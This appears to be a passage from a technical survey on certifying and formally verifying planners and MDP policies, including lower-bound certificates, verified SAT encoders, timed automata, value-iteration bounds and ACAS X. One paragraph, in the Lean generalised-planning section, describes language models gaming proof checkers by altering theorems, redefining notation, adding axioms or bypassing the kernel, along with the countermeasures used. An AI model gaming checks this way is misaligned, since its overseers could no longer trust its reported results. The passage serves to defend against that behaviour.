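Dold and colleagues show that A* can record φ during the search, since constructing it afterward would be tedious. A* keeps a list of states it has found but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the best known cost of reaching the state and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. When A* returns a plan of cost *B*, every state still on the list has *g* + *h* ≥ *B*.

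The recorded φ consists of a gate for each expanded state and an invariant that the heuristic has to supply for the states still on the list. Each gate holds at cost *g* or more, and the invariant shows that no path through the listed states reaches the goal for less than *B*. Because *B* is unknown until the search ends, A* writes placeholders such as "the cost is at least *B* − 2" and defines them once it has found a plan.

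The heuristic h-max ignores anything that actions make false, and it estimates the cost of achieving several conditions as the cost of the most expensive one. In the robot's initial state, carrying the medicine costs 1 and reaching the ward costs 2. The handover needs both, so h-max takes the larger cost, 2, and adds 1 for the handover itself. The estimate is 3, below the true cost of 5.

After the first step, h-max is more accurate. Once the robot has picked up the medicine, the estimate is 4, which is exact. If the robot leaves without the medicine, the estimate is infinite, because the robot can never return to the pharmacy to fetch it. A* therefore expands only the states along the lift plan. It also generates the states where the robot is in the isolation room or the lift without the medicine, but it doesn't expand them.

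For the isolation room, h-max supplies the invariant that, below a cost of 5, the robot is not in the pharmacy or the lift and does not carry the medicine, and nobody has delivered it. The only applicable action takes the robot to the ward, where the invariant still holds. The certificate therefore covers the state in which the robot is on the ward without the medicine, which the search never found.

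A pattern database stores precomputed costs of solving a simplified task from each of its states. The simplified task keeps only a few of the original variables. If it keeps only the three that describe the medicine, the remaining cost is 2 while the medicine is in the pharmacy, 1 while the robot carries it and 0 after delivery. For *B* = 5, the invariant therefore requires the cost so far to be at least 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Picking up the medicine and handing it over each raise this minimum by 1, but they also add 1 to the cost so far, so they preserve the invariant. Moves preserve it too, because they add to the cost without changing the minimum.

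This database is too weak to reduce the robot planner's search, so A* has to expand every relevant state. Its advantage is that the same invariant works for every state, so the planner proves the inductivity and goal lemmas only once, whereas h-max needs a new invariant for each state it evaluates.

If a bug makes the heuristic overestimate and A* returns a suboptimal plan, at least one of the three proofs will fail.

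### What certification costs

Dold and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to certifying optimal plans, both by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023). One proves that no cheaper plan exists by showing that a modified task is unsolvable, but that task can have exponentially more variables and actions. The other extends the 2018 proof system for unsolvability and avoids this growth. Mugdan and colleagues also proposed five properties that optimality certificates should have, which can be used to compare the extended proof system with lower-bound certificates.

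| Property | Meaning | Extended proof system | Lower-bound certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | if the verifier accepts, the plan is optimal | proved | proved |
| Completeness | every optimal plan has a certificate | proved | proved |
| Efficient generation | the planner's extra work is at most polynomial | no clear answer | constant factor for A* with h-max or pattern databases |
| Efficient verification | checking time is polynomial in the size of the task and certificate | no clear answer | yes |
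| Generality | many kinds of planner can produce certificates | no clear answer | conjectured |

Pattern databases illustrate the difference in generality. Their costs come from searching backwards from the goal, and Dold and colleagues see no clear way for the earlier system to certify these costs without repeating the simplified search for every state.

Efficient verification does not remove the limit set by NP and PSPACE, because the certificate may be exponentially long. Generating the certificate is efficient only relative to the search, because it adds a constant multiple of the work A* already does, and A* may expand an enormous number of states. A search that expands ten million states must record at least ten million gates.

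The size of this constant is unknown. Dold and colleagues derive it by analysing the algorithm and report no experiments, so they give no figures for run time, checking time or the number of tasks solved. For solvers of propositional formulas, Koops (2025) reports in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* that writing proofs takes up to about 10% of solving time, and checking them takes up to about ten times solving time. He describes much worse performance for the richer problems that use VeriPB, where writing the proof sometimes slows the solver by a factor of ten or more. He lists planning among these uses, but the figure cannot come from Dold and colleagues' paper. A slowdown of this size would matter much more for a plan that takes a night to find than for one that takes a second.

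Other fields have made certificates routine. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual competition for propositional solvers has required proofs for about a decade, and optimisation competitions now have certified optimality too. Planning lags behind, partly because its strongest methods are hard to certify. Dold and colleagues regard cost partitioning, which combines several heuristics without counting any action's cost twice, as perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning. They believe that pseudo-Boolean constraints can handle it but have not yet shown how.

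*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof in Isabelle/HOL that the certificates are sound and that a completed run of A* with h-max or a pattern database yields a valid one. The formalization replaces reverse unit propagation with a more permissive rule that accepts any step that follows logically. This change does not affect the soundness result, but it means the theorems do not establish how long a proof has to be, so they do not show that certificates take little computation.

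Language models did most of this formalisation. According to a note in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash formalised the part up to the soundness theorem with Traytel steering them, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little interaction. A person still has to check that the definitions match what Dold and colleagues meant.

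### One proof for a whole domain

A lower-bound certificate covers only one task, but a hospital robot may need a new plan every few minutes. In LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues use heuristics from a language model and need only one new proof per domain, which shows that the heuristic never overestimates. A second proof, shared by all domains, shows that A* returns optimal plans with any such heuristic.

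The proof for each heuristic *h* shows that *h*(*s*) = 0 in every goal state *s*, and that *h*(*s*) ≤ cost(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) for every action *a* that leads from *s* to *s*′. Each action can therefore lower the estimate by no more than the action's cost. Since the estimate must reach zero by the end of the plan, the estimate at the start can't exceed the plan's total cost. These two conditions serve the same purpose as the goal and inductivity lemmas.

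One of the domains, Miconic, has a lift that takes passengers to their floors, and every action costs 1. The heuristic is

2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (floors the lift still has to visit).

A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a passenger already aboard only needs to leave. Each required floor counts once, however many passengers need it. Suppose the lift is on floor 2 and two passengers on floor 3 want to go to floor 1. The estimate is 4 for the waiting passengers, 0 for passengers aboard and 2 for the floors, which makes 6. The best plan also takes six actions: two moves, two boardings and two exits. No single action can lower the estimate by more than 1, because a move reaches at most one required floor, and boarding or leaving changes only the passenger count.

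Safe heuristics are easy to find, since one that always returns zero never overestimates, but it is harder to find one that also guides the search well. With a limit of five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs, solved 272. More than half of this lead comes from a single domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan's heuristic detects when a worker has too few usable spanners left. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five of the thirteen domains.

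Pereira and colleagues also compared LeanPlan's verified search with Scorpion. With a heuristic that gives no guidance, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion 166, and LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long on the competition tasks that both solved. Developing a heuristic and its proof took the language model about 70 minutes per domain on average and cost $17.30. That is little time and money if the hospital uses the result for thousands of deliveries, but a certificate makes more sense for a single unusual task.

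For each task in these experiments, all planners that solved it found plans of the same cost, so the proofs exposed no wrong answers from Scorpion, which has a mature code base. The case for proof is stronger for new or heavily modified planners and for heuristics written by a language model, which have no such track record. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) take a related approach in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, where they verify a planner that uses a standard heuristic.

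LeanPlan currently requires every action to cost 1, so the hospital would have to split the lift ride into two steps to use it. When LeanPlan finds no plan, it also does not guarantee that none exists. Its heuristics return whole numbers and use a very large one in place of infinity, and the proofs only cover plans that cost less than this number. If the lift broke down, the staff would still need a certificate to know that the robot has no permitted way to the ward.

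## Proving the planning software correct

Validators and certificates help only if the planner outputs something to check. If the planner misses a plan and stops without a certificate, nobody learns that a plan existed. A proof about the planning program itself covers every task the program accepts, and it can rule out this failure by establishing completeness, which means that the program finds a plan whenever one exists. Such a proof usually leaves out time and memory limits, so a correct program can still fail to finish.

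Proving planning software correct takes far more work than writing it. Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote about 17,500 lines of proof for about 1,200 lines of Standard ML. Wang and Abdulaziz report that the verified validator for classical plans is about 3,000 lines of Isabelle, and the one for temporal plans is about 6,500.

Verified programs are slowest where clever optimisation matters most. One verified SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a propositional formula, is ten to a hundred times slower than the established solver MiniSat. Yet a verified checker for SAT solvers' certificates is faster than a standard unverified one. Researchers therefore often verify the parts of a planner where speed matters least and check the output of the rest.

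### From planning task to formula and back

A SAT-based planner gives a SAT solver its formula for plans of at most *h* steps. If the formula has no solution, the planner tries a larger *h*. Abdulaziz and Kurz start from tasks that the planner Fast Downward has grounded. The variables in these tasks can have more than two values. The hospital robot's task needs only two such variables. One is the robot's position, which has four values, and the other is whether the medicine is in the pharmacy, with the robot or delivered.

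The translation has four stages, each with its own correctness proof:

1. The program turns the contents of the input file into a mathematical description of the task.
2. It gives every value its own true-or-false variable. For the robot, this produces the seven variables used so far.
3. It builds the formula for the chosen *h*.
4. It replaces the variables with numbers and writes the formula in the format that SAT solvers read.

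For *h* = 4, the robot's formula has a copy of the seven variables for each time from 0 to 4, and a variable for each of the six actions at each of the four steps. That makes 35 + 24 = 59 variables. The formula combines the following constraints:

- At time 0, the robot and the medicine are in the pharmacy, and everything else is false.
- At time 4, the medicine is delivered.
- If an action takes place at step *t*, its preconditions hold at time *t* and its effects at time *t* + 1.
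- A variable changes only if an action that changes it takes place. If "medicine delivered" is false at time 3 and true at time 4, the robot handed the medicine over at step 3.
- Two interfering actions never take place in the same step.

The last constraint is needed because the encoding lets several actions share a step if they would work in any order, which keeps *h* and the formula small. For example, two robots in different corridors could both move in one step. Picking up the medicine and leaving the pharmacy interfere, because the robot must be in the pharmacy to pick up the medicine and leaving makes that false.

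With *h* = 3, the formula has no solution. The robot would have to be on the ward with the medicine by time 2, so it would have to leave the pharmacy at step 0. It cannot pick up the medicine in the same step, and at step 1 it is no longer in the pharmacy. With *h* = 4 and no rule about the isolation room, there are two solutions, one for each route. The solver may return either, because the formula does not include costs.

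A decoder turns the solution back into a plan by listing the actions whose variables are true, in order of their steps. Because the solver is unverified, the decoder confirms that the solution satisfies the formula before returning a plan. If the solver reports no solution, a verified checker examines the solver's certificate. A solver bug can therefore prevent the user from getting an answer, but it cannot cause the user to get a false one.

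Together, the proofs of the four stages show that every solution of the formula decodes into a valid plan (soundness) and that the formula has a solution if the task has a valid plan of at most *h* actions (completeness).

An encoder that always stopped with an error message would satisfy these theorems without ever producing a formula. In an earlier version of the paper, Abdulaziz and Kurz rule this out by also proving that the encoder fails only if the task is malformed, an action has contradictory preconditions, or an action has conditional effects, which occur only in some of the states where the action is applicable. They realised only while writing the proof in Isabelle that it needed the restriction on conditional effects, and they suspect that the step that required it would have been glossed over in a proof on paper.

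A formula without a solution shows only that no plan of up to *h* actions exists. It shows that there is no plan at all only if *h* is at least the length of the longest plan anyone could need. For the robot, 127 is enough, because a longer plan would repeat a state. Other algorithms, some of them verified, can compute smaller limits for many tasks.

### The errors in Madagascar

Abdulaziz and Kurz tested their encoder against Madagascar on competition tasks, with values of *h* from 2 to 100 and an upper limit computed for each task. They passed both sets of formulas to the solver Kissat and allowed 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for encoding and solving.

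Madagascar's false "no plan" answers all came from versions of two domains, Rovers and PARCPrinter. Madagascar had added constraints that prevented actions that did not interfere with each other from sharing a step, like forbidding two robots in different corridors to move at the same time. The formula therefore excluded any plan that needed two such actions in one step to stay within *h*.

A certificate from the SAT solver would not have revealed this error, because the mistake was in the translation from the task to the formula. Madagascar's formula had no solution, so a proof of that would have been correct. In 2020, Eriksson and Helmert described certifying that such a formula rules out shorter plans as an open problem, and the verified encoder solves it. The encoder also helps with testing, since it can supply reliable answers for tasks whose correct answer nobody knows in advance.

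The verified encoder is about ten times slower than Madagascar's. It also builds the entire formula in memory before writing any of it, and often runs out of space. The table shows how many formulas Kissat solved within the limits, for each of four domains and for all 26 together.

| Domain | Formulas with a solution: Madagascar | Formulas with a solution: verified | Formulas without a solution: Madagascar | Formulas without a solution: verified |
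|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 31 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Logistics | 986 | 358 | 1,031 | 452 |
| Transport | 78 | 2 | 134 | 18 |
| Pegsol | 114 | 3 | 200 | 237 |
| All domains | 6,103 | 4,015 | 6,046 | 3,952 |

Kissat solved about two thirds as many formulas with the verified encoder as with Madagascar's, but the gap varies greatly between domains. It solved most of the verified encoder's formulas faster than Madagascar's. The lost time comes mainly from writing the formulas. For example, the verified encoder stores data in balanced trees instead of arrays, which makes every access slower. Future versions could be faster without weakening the theorems, although someone would have to prove each improvement correct.

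### A fast model checker between verified programs

Wang and Abdulaziz combine verified and unverified parts in the same way to prove that no plan exists for tasks whose actions have durations. In one of their examples, a worker in a dark cellar has to mend three broken fuses by the light of a single match. The match burns for 5 seconds and has to stay lit throughout each repair. Mending a fuse takes 2 seconds, and the worker has only one free hand, so has to mend the fuses one at a time. This takes at least 6 seconds, so there is no plan. A program cannot establish this by trying every plan, because an action can start at infinitely many times.

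A verified encoder translates the task into a network of timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate. Its transitions can reset the clocks or depend on their readings. Each action has its own automaton, which can be inactive, starting, running or ending. One clock measures the time since the action started, so the match must go out after exactly 5 seconds. A second clock measures the time since the action ended, and together these clocks keep interfering starts and ends apart in time. A counter records how many running actions need the light, and the match cannot go out while the count is above zero. Another automaton sets up the initial state and moves to a location called "goal" once all the fuses are mended and no action is running.

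The model checker TChecker then searches the network for a path to the goal location. It groups clock readings into zones so it doesn't have to consider every possible time separately. If it finds none, it outputs the explored states as a certificate, which plays the same role as the separating set for the robot with a broken lift. A checker that other researchers had verified in Isabelle examines the certificate.

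Wang and Abdulaziz prove that if the task has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal location, so if the network cannot reach it, there is no valid plan. The converse does not hold in general, but the argument does not depend on it. Suppose a robot's battery must stay above a minimum charge throughout a trip. The network tests such numerical conditions only at the start and end of each action, so it might reach its goal even though the charge drops below the minimum in between. The system would then fail to prove that the task is unsolvable, but it would never declare a solvable task unsolvable for this reason.

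Nobody has to trust TChecker, because the verified checker checks its certificate against the original network. The trusted base consists of the program that parses the PDDL files, the grounding program, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compiler, and the computer. The grounding program seems the most likely of these to cause a harmful error, because it is complex and specific to this system. If it left out the action of riding the lift, the rest of the system could correctly prove that the remaining task has no plan, and the hospital would receive a certified "no plan" answer even though the lift works. Wang and Abdulaziz intend to verify the grounding program too.

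The guarantee also requires that no action overlap with another copy of itself and that numerical variables have whole-number values within limits the system can work out in advance. If the system cannot find such limits, it gives no verdict.

In the evaluation, each system had 30 minutes and 48 GB of memory per task. All the others are unverified.

| System | MatchCellar (9 tasks) | Sync (8) | Painter (12) | Majsp-1 (128) | Majsp-2 (240) | Total proved unsolvable (397) |
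|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuXmv | 2 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 112 | 146 |
| TAMER, CTP version | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 88 | 112 |
| OPTIC | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 106 |
| Verified system | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| UPPAAL | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 54 | 66 |
| TAMER, FTP version | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The verified system is competitive with some of its rivals, but it proved only about half as many tasks unsolvable as nuXmv. It got no results in Majsp-1, where robots carry pallets on limited battery power. Tools that reason directly about the relation between charge and distance do better there than tools that explore states. The verified encoder contributes little to the shortfall, because almost all the running time goes into TChecker's search and into reading and checking the certificate. Certificates can also grow abruptly. The third MatchCellar task takes about half a second and produces a certificate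 of less than 1 MB, but the fourth takes seven minutes and produces one of 835 MB.

Verifying an entire model checker would remove the risk that an unverified one crashes or stops without an answer, as TChecker did on 11 tasks. Wang and Abdulaziz think a fully verified checker most likely could not match the speed of the best unverified solvers. The combined design therefore does not guarantee an answer.

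It also took 43,200 lines of Isabelle, of which people wrote 52%. Versions of Claude wrote more than 99% of the extension to numerical variables. This does not weaken the proofs, but about 800 of the machine-written lines define numerical planning, and a person has to check any of these definitions that the final theorem depends on.

### Programs that solve a whole domain

Some domains need no search, because one strategy solves every task. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts. Each spanner works only once. The worker can pick up every spanner on the way and then tighten each nut with a different one. A generalised plan is a program that carries out such a strategy for any task in its domain.

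In Lean, a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type, so checking the proof means type-checking the program. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick applied this idea to individual plans in *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020). They treated a plan as a function in the programming language Agda and expressed the plan's preconditions and results as the function's type. Agda's type checker then validates each plan individually.

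*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* extends the guarantee to all tasks of a domain. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote each generalised plan as a Lean program. The researchers ran each program on six small tasks and checked the resulting plans with VAL. Ten of the thirteen programs passed at the first attempt, and the other three passed after one correction. The model then had to prove that each program returns a valid plan for every initial state and goal that meet the domain's stated constraints. Such a proof makes the program sound and complete for those tasks, though its plans may be inefficient.

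For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof within a few attempts. For the other six, it output a message that the proof was too complex to write at once. The researchers then had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller lemmas and repair them one by one, which worked for five of the six. Transport still had no proof, although its program solved every easy and medium task in a standard test set. Producing a program and its proof took 9 to 54 minutes.

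A language model can also get a "proof" accepted without proving the intended statement. It might change the theorem, redefine the notation, add an unjustified axiom or bypass the kernel. The researchers therefore rejected custom notation, required the theorem to appear exactly as they had written it and allowed only Lean's standard axioms. They also rebuilt the finished file from scratch and ran a separate checker on it. Anyone who accepts proofs from a language model needs similar precautions.

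The success rate of twelve out of thirteen depends on considerable human help. The researchers gave the model strategies in pseudocode from earlier work, after checking them and revising them where necessary. For every domain except Rovers, people had already shown by hand that earlier Python programs solved all tasks. The researchers also supplied properties that hold in every reachable state, such as that each nut is either loose or tightened. An ordinary Python program translates the PDDL domain into Lean. The argument that the translation preserves the meaning is on paper, so the translator is part of the trusted base.

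Most importantly, people had to specify which tasks the program must solve. In the Spanner domain, for example, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, and the path must not lead back to an earlier location. If the constraints allow even one unsolvable task, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. If they are too strict, the proof covers fewer tasks than the user may expect. The researchers left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because specifying which of their tasks are solvable was not straightforward.

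A hospital would face this difficulty whenever a route can be blocked. The constraints for its robot would have to include a working lift, because the isolation-room rule would otherwise leave no permitted plan. When the lift is broken, the theorem does not apply, and the program might return a plan that cannot work. The hospital would therefore have to check that the constraints hold before each delivery, or run a validator on the plan after all.

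## Verifying policies when outcomes are uncertain

Classical planning has to treat the hospital lift as either working or broken, but a real lift may respond to most calls and fail on a few. The robot then needs a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A validator cannot check a policy by executing it once, because the same policy can produce many runs, or infinitely many. Verification has to establish an average or a probability over all of them.

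### The value of a policy

In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action *a* has a cost, and P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads from state *s* to state *s*′. The value *J*(*s*) of a policy π is the expected total cost of following it from *s* until it reaches a goal state. It is zero in goal states. In every other state,

*J*(*s*) = cost(π(*s*)) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) · *J*(*s*′),

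where the sum runs over all possible next states. The value is therefore the cost of the next action plus the average cost of what remains. The lowest value that any policy can achieve, *V*(*s*), satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [cost(*a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)].

Suppose the hospital builds a ramp to the ward. The lift, when it works reliably, gets the robot there in 4 minutes. The ramp takes 2 minutes, but with probability 0.01 the robot tips over and the staff need another 100 minutes to finish the delivery. The expected time is 4 minutes by lift and 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3 minutes by ramp, so the optimal policy uses the ramp.

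The ramp policy has the lowest average time, but about one delivery in a hundred takes 102 minutes. A proof that its expected time is the lowest possible would be correct but would not prevent those delays. If a patient needs the medicine within 10 minutes, the hospital should maximise the probability of arriving by then, which is 1 for the lift and 0.99 for the ramp. It could also keep the original objective and assign a larger penalty to tipping over. The lift becomes optimal once that penalty exceeds 200 minutes, but someone has to decide how bad a late delivery is.

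A policy is optimal only with respect to an objective. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) mentions three typical objectives: minimising the expected cost until a given number of repairs, maximising the probability of operating for 1,000 steps, and minimising the probability of reaching a bad state. A policy that is best for one objective can be poor for another.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

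Programs called probabilistic model checkers compute these values and probabilities. Their standard method, value iteration, starts with an estimate of zero for every state that is not a goal. It then repeatedly substitutes the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones. The estimates approach the true values from below, and the program usually stops when they change by less than a chosen tolerance.

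A small change between rounds of value iteration does not imply a small error in the estimate. Suppose a robot can only keep calling an unreliable lift, which responds to each call with probability 0.01, and each call costs 1. The robot needs 100 calls on average, so the true expected cost is 100. Value iteration starts at 0 and computes each new estimate as 1 + 0.99 × the old one. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops after 460 rounds at an estimate of about 99.02, so the error is about 0.98, nearly 100 times the tolerance.

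| Round | Estimate | Change in this round | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 99.00 |
| 100 | 63.40 | 0.3697 | 36.60 |
| 300 | 95.10 | 0.0495 | 4.90 |
| 460 | 99.02 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The final error is 98 times the tolerance. In this example, the error is always 99 times the latest change. If the lift answered only one call in 10,000, the error would be 9,999 times the change. We can calculate this factor because the task has a single uncertain action, but in a large MDP the factor is unknown. Hartmanns and Kaminski write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) that the tolerance has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

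Model checkers that use value iteration can return inaccurate probabilities. Quatmann and Katoen constructed a small Markov decision process in which the best policy reaches its target with probability 0.75. Even with a tolerance of 0.000001, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248. If the target were a collision, this error would understate the risk, because value iteration approaches the true probability from below.

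Discounting avoids this problem by changing the objective. It multiplies the penalty at each successive step by another factor of λ, which is below 1, so later penalties count for less. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, the program can stop once the estimates change by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ). With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, that limit is about 0.0013. But an accident 50 steps from now carries only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its full penalty. This may be reasonable for financial losses but is hard to justify for injuries.

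### Bounds that certify the answer

Instead of trusting the stopping test, a checker can ask for an upper and a lower bound on the value of every state. Both must be zero in goal states. Elsewhere, an upper bound *u* and a lower bound *l* must satisfy

*u*(*s*) ≥ cost(*a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *u*(*s*′) for the action *a* that the policy chooses,

*l*(*s*) ≤ cost(*a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *l*(*s*′) for every available action *a*.

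The upper bound works because the cost of the policy's first step plus the average upper bound afterwards is at most *u*(*s*). The same holds at each later step, so the expected cost of any number of steps never exceeds *u*(*s*). The lower bound resembles LeanPlan's condition on heuristics, except that it averages over the possible next states instead of using a single one. It has to hold for every action because it must rule out better policies as well as bound the cost of this one.

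For the unreliable lift, an upper bound of 100 passes because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program gives its final estimate of 99.02 as an upper bound, the check fails, because 1 + 0.99 × 99.02 is about 99.03. As a lower bound, 99.02 passes. Each check takes one multiplication and one addition. Together they show that the estimate might be too low but is not too high, which 460 rounds of value iteration did not show.

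These inequalities suffice when every action has a positive cost. The probability of reaching a goal involves no such cost, so a lower bound on it needs further evidence. Suppose someone claims that a robot reaches the ward with probability at least 0.9, but its policy is to wait in the lobby forever. The claim is false, yet the inequality holds because the only next state is the lobby again, where the claimed probability is also 0.9.

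*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) closes this gap with a ranking function. The function assigns 0 to target states and a whole number to every other state whose claimed probability of reaching a target is positive. From each of these other states, the policy must have some chance of moving to a state with a lower number. The waiting robot can only return to the lobby, so it never reaches a lower-numbered state and the lobby can't be given a valid number. An upper bound on the probability of an accident, which is often the bound a safety argument requires, needs no ranking function.

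One way to find suitable bounds is interval iteration, which runs value iteration from below and from above and stops when the two estimates are close enough. For this to work, the program may first have to merge groups of states between which a policy could circulate forever. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave the correct answer but needed about 300,000 rounds. Hartmanns and Kaminski instead run ordinary value iteration, guess an upper bound slightly above the result and test it. For the lift, adding 2 to the estimate gives 101.02, which passes, while adding 0.5 gives 99.52, which fails. After a failed guess, their algorithm improves the lower estimate and tries again.

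Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and wrote a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. With 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per task, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark tasks using at least one of two algorithms, with bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Certification usually made Storm's exact algorithm at most twice as slow and interval iteration about 1.5 to 4 times as slow. Producing certificates usually took less than a minute for MDPs with up to 100,000 states, but Storm usually ran out of time above ten million states. The checker usually took no more than 30 seconds for up to a million states, and much of that time went to reading the files.

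Rounding was a major obstacle because computers normally store probabilities as floating-point numbers, and a tiny rounding error can make a correct bound fail an exact inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues got more valid certificates by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The certificates also helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm. However, they have not verified the part of Storm that builds the MDP from its description, so a certificate could be correct for the wrong MDP.

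### Solvers with a correctness proof

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, verified the solvers themselves, proving four algorithms for discounted problems correct in Isabelle/HOL and generating executable programs from them. The definitions and proofs took about 13,000 lines. They also found a gap in a textbook proof about Gauss-Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses each new estimate immediately. The textbook had assumed without proof that a certain best choice of actions always exists.

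They tested the programs on 47 tasks from a 2018 planning competition, with four hours and 4 GB of memory per task. The totals below combine their results for ten domains.

| Program | Arithmetic | Verified result | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, value iteration | floating-point | no | 35 |
| Storm | exact | no | 29 |
| Verified value iteration | exact | yes | 24 |
| Verified modified policy iteration | exact | yes | 27 |
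| Verified value iteration, adapted | floating-point | no | 41 |
| Unverified solver, then verified last step | floating-point, then exact | yes | 40 |

Exact arithmetic accounts for much of the difference, because the fractions grow longer with every round. The adapted program solved 41 tasks but lost its guarantee, because the proof does not cover rounding errors. The method in the last row avoids this problem by using a fast, unverified program for nearly all the computation, then a verified program for one exact update on the result. Because the problems are discounted, if that update changes the result by a small enough amount, the resulting policy is proven to be nearly optimal. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends verification to factored MDPs, which describe states by their variables and so need not list every state.

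Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, accounted for rounding errors in their proof. Their program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and they proved that the true probability always lies between them. On 49 benchmark tasks with one million to 100 million states, it was about as fast as the unverified versions in the model checker mcsta, and no task reached the ten-minute limit. They did not prove that the bounds become close, although this happened in every test. The proof also does not cover the code that reads and simplifies the MDP beforehand.

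Kohlen and colleagues give a good reason for such effort. Quatmann and Katoen proposed sound value iteration to replace the faulty stopping test, but the published pseudocode contains a subtle omission. It affects only one of 78 models in a standard benchmark set, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

### Safe advice in the air

A proof that a policy is optimal for an MDP does not rule out unsafe outcomes, as aircraft collision avoidance shows. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, for installation on all large aircraft, to succeed TCAS, the first onboard system, which dates from the 1970s. ACAS X gives pilots vertical advisories, such as to climb or descend, and its designers derived these by optimising an MDP. An MDP suits the problem because a pilot may react late and the other aircraft may change course. But a policy that minimises expected cost can allow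 a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, analysed safety separately from the optimisation. They used a hybrid system, which models both continuous motion and discrete decisions, to determine the positions in which a given advisory is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover.

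A simplified encounter illustrates such a safe region. Two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and one is advised to climb. Suppose its pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then climbs at a constant 25 feet per second, while the other aircraft stays level. If the aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass, the pilot needs 4 seconds of climbing, so the advisory is safe if at least 9 seconds remain before they pass. If the pilot took 8 seconds to react, the advisory would need at least 12 seconds, and one issued with 10 seconds remaining would no longer be safe.

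The proof uses two descriptions of the safe region. The implicit one requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every relevant time, and the explicit one gives the resulting conditions directly, like the 9-second limit above. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the theorem for the first of several models. The theorem assumes the encounter starts in the safe region. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the safe-region test or leaves the old one in force. The pilot then adjusts the aircraft's vertical motion, and both aircraft move. Under these conditions, no collision occurs, however many rounds there are.

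When Jeannin and colleagues compared this theorem with the advisories of the ACAS X version current at the time, they found cases where the system gave advice that the theorem did not support. These cases do not prove that the aircraft would collide, because under the first model an advisory is safe only if it never needs a follow-up, whereas ACAS X can change its advice as the encounter develops. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the verification to subsequent advisories. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a hybrid game, in which different players control different choices.

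A Bellman certificate would not have revealed these conflicts, because it can show that a table of advisories minimises expected cost in the MDP, but the conflicts concern distances between aircraft in continuous flight. The hybrid proof is also limited, since it covers only pilots who react as the model assumes. It makes sense to check a safety-critical policy's optimisation and its safety property separately, as the two proofs can fail for different reasons.

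### Policies in neural networks

When there are too many states to list in a table, designers often train a neural network to choose the actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes step-wise verification as the most mature approach to checking such policies. Step-wise verification examines one decision at a time and needs no model of the environment. Its specification consists of a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the permitted outputs. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous system near an obstacle, where the postcondition rules out the action that would cause a collision.

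Suppose a robot uses a tiny network whose input is the distance *x* to an obstacle, between 0 and 1 metre, and drives forward only if the network's output is positive. The network computes *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*), and its output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.6. Since *h*₁ + *h*₂ is always 1 in this range, the output is always −0.6 and the robot never drives forward.

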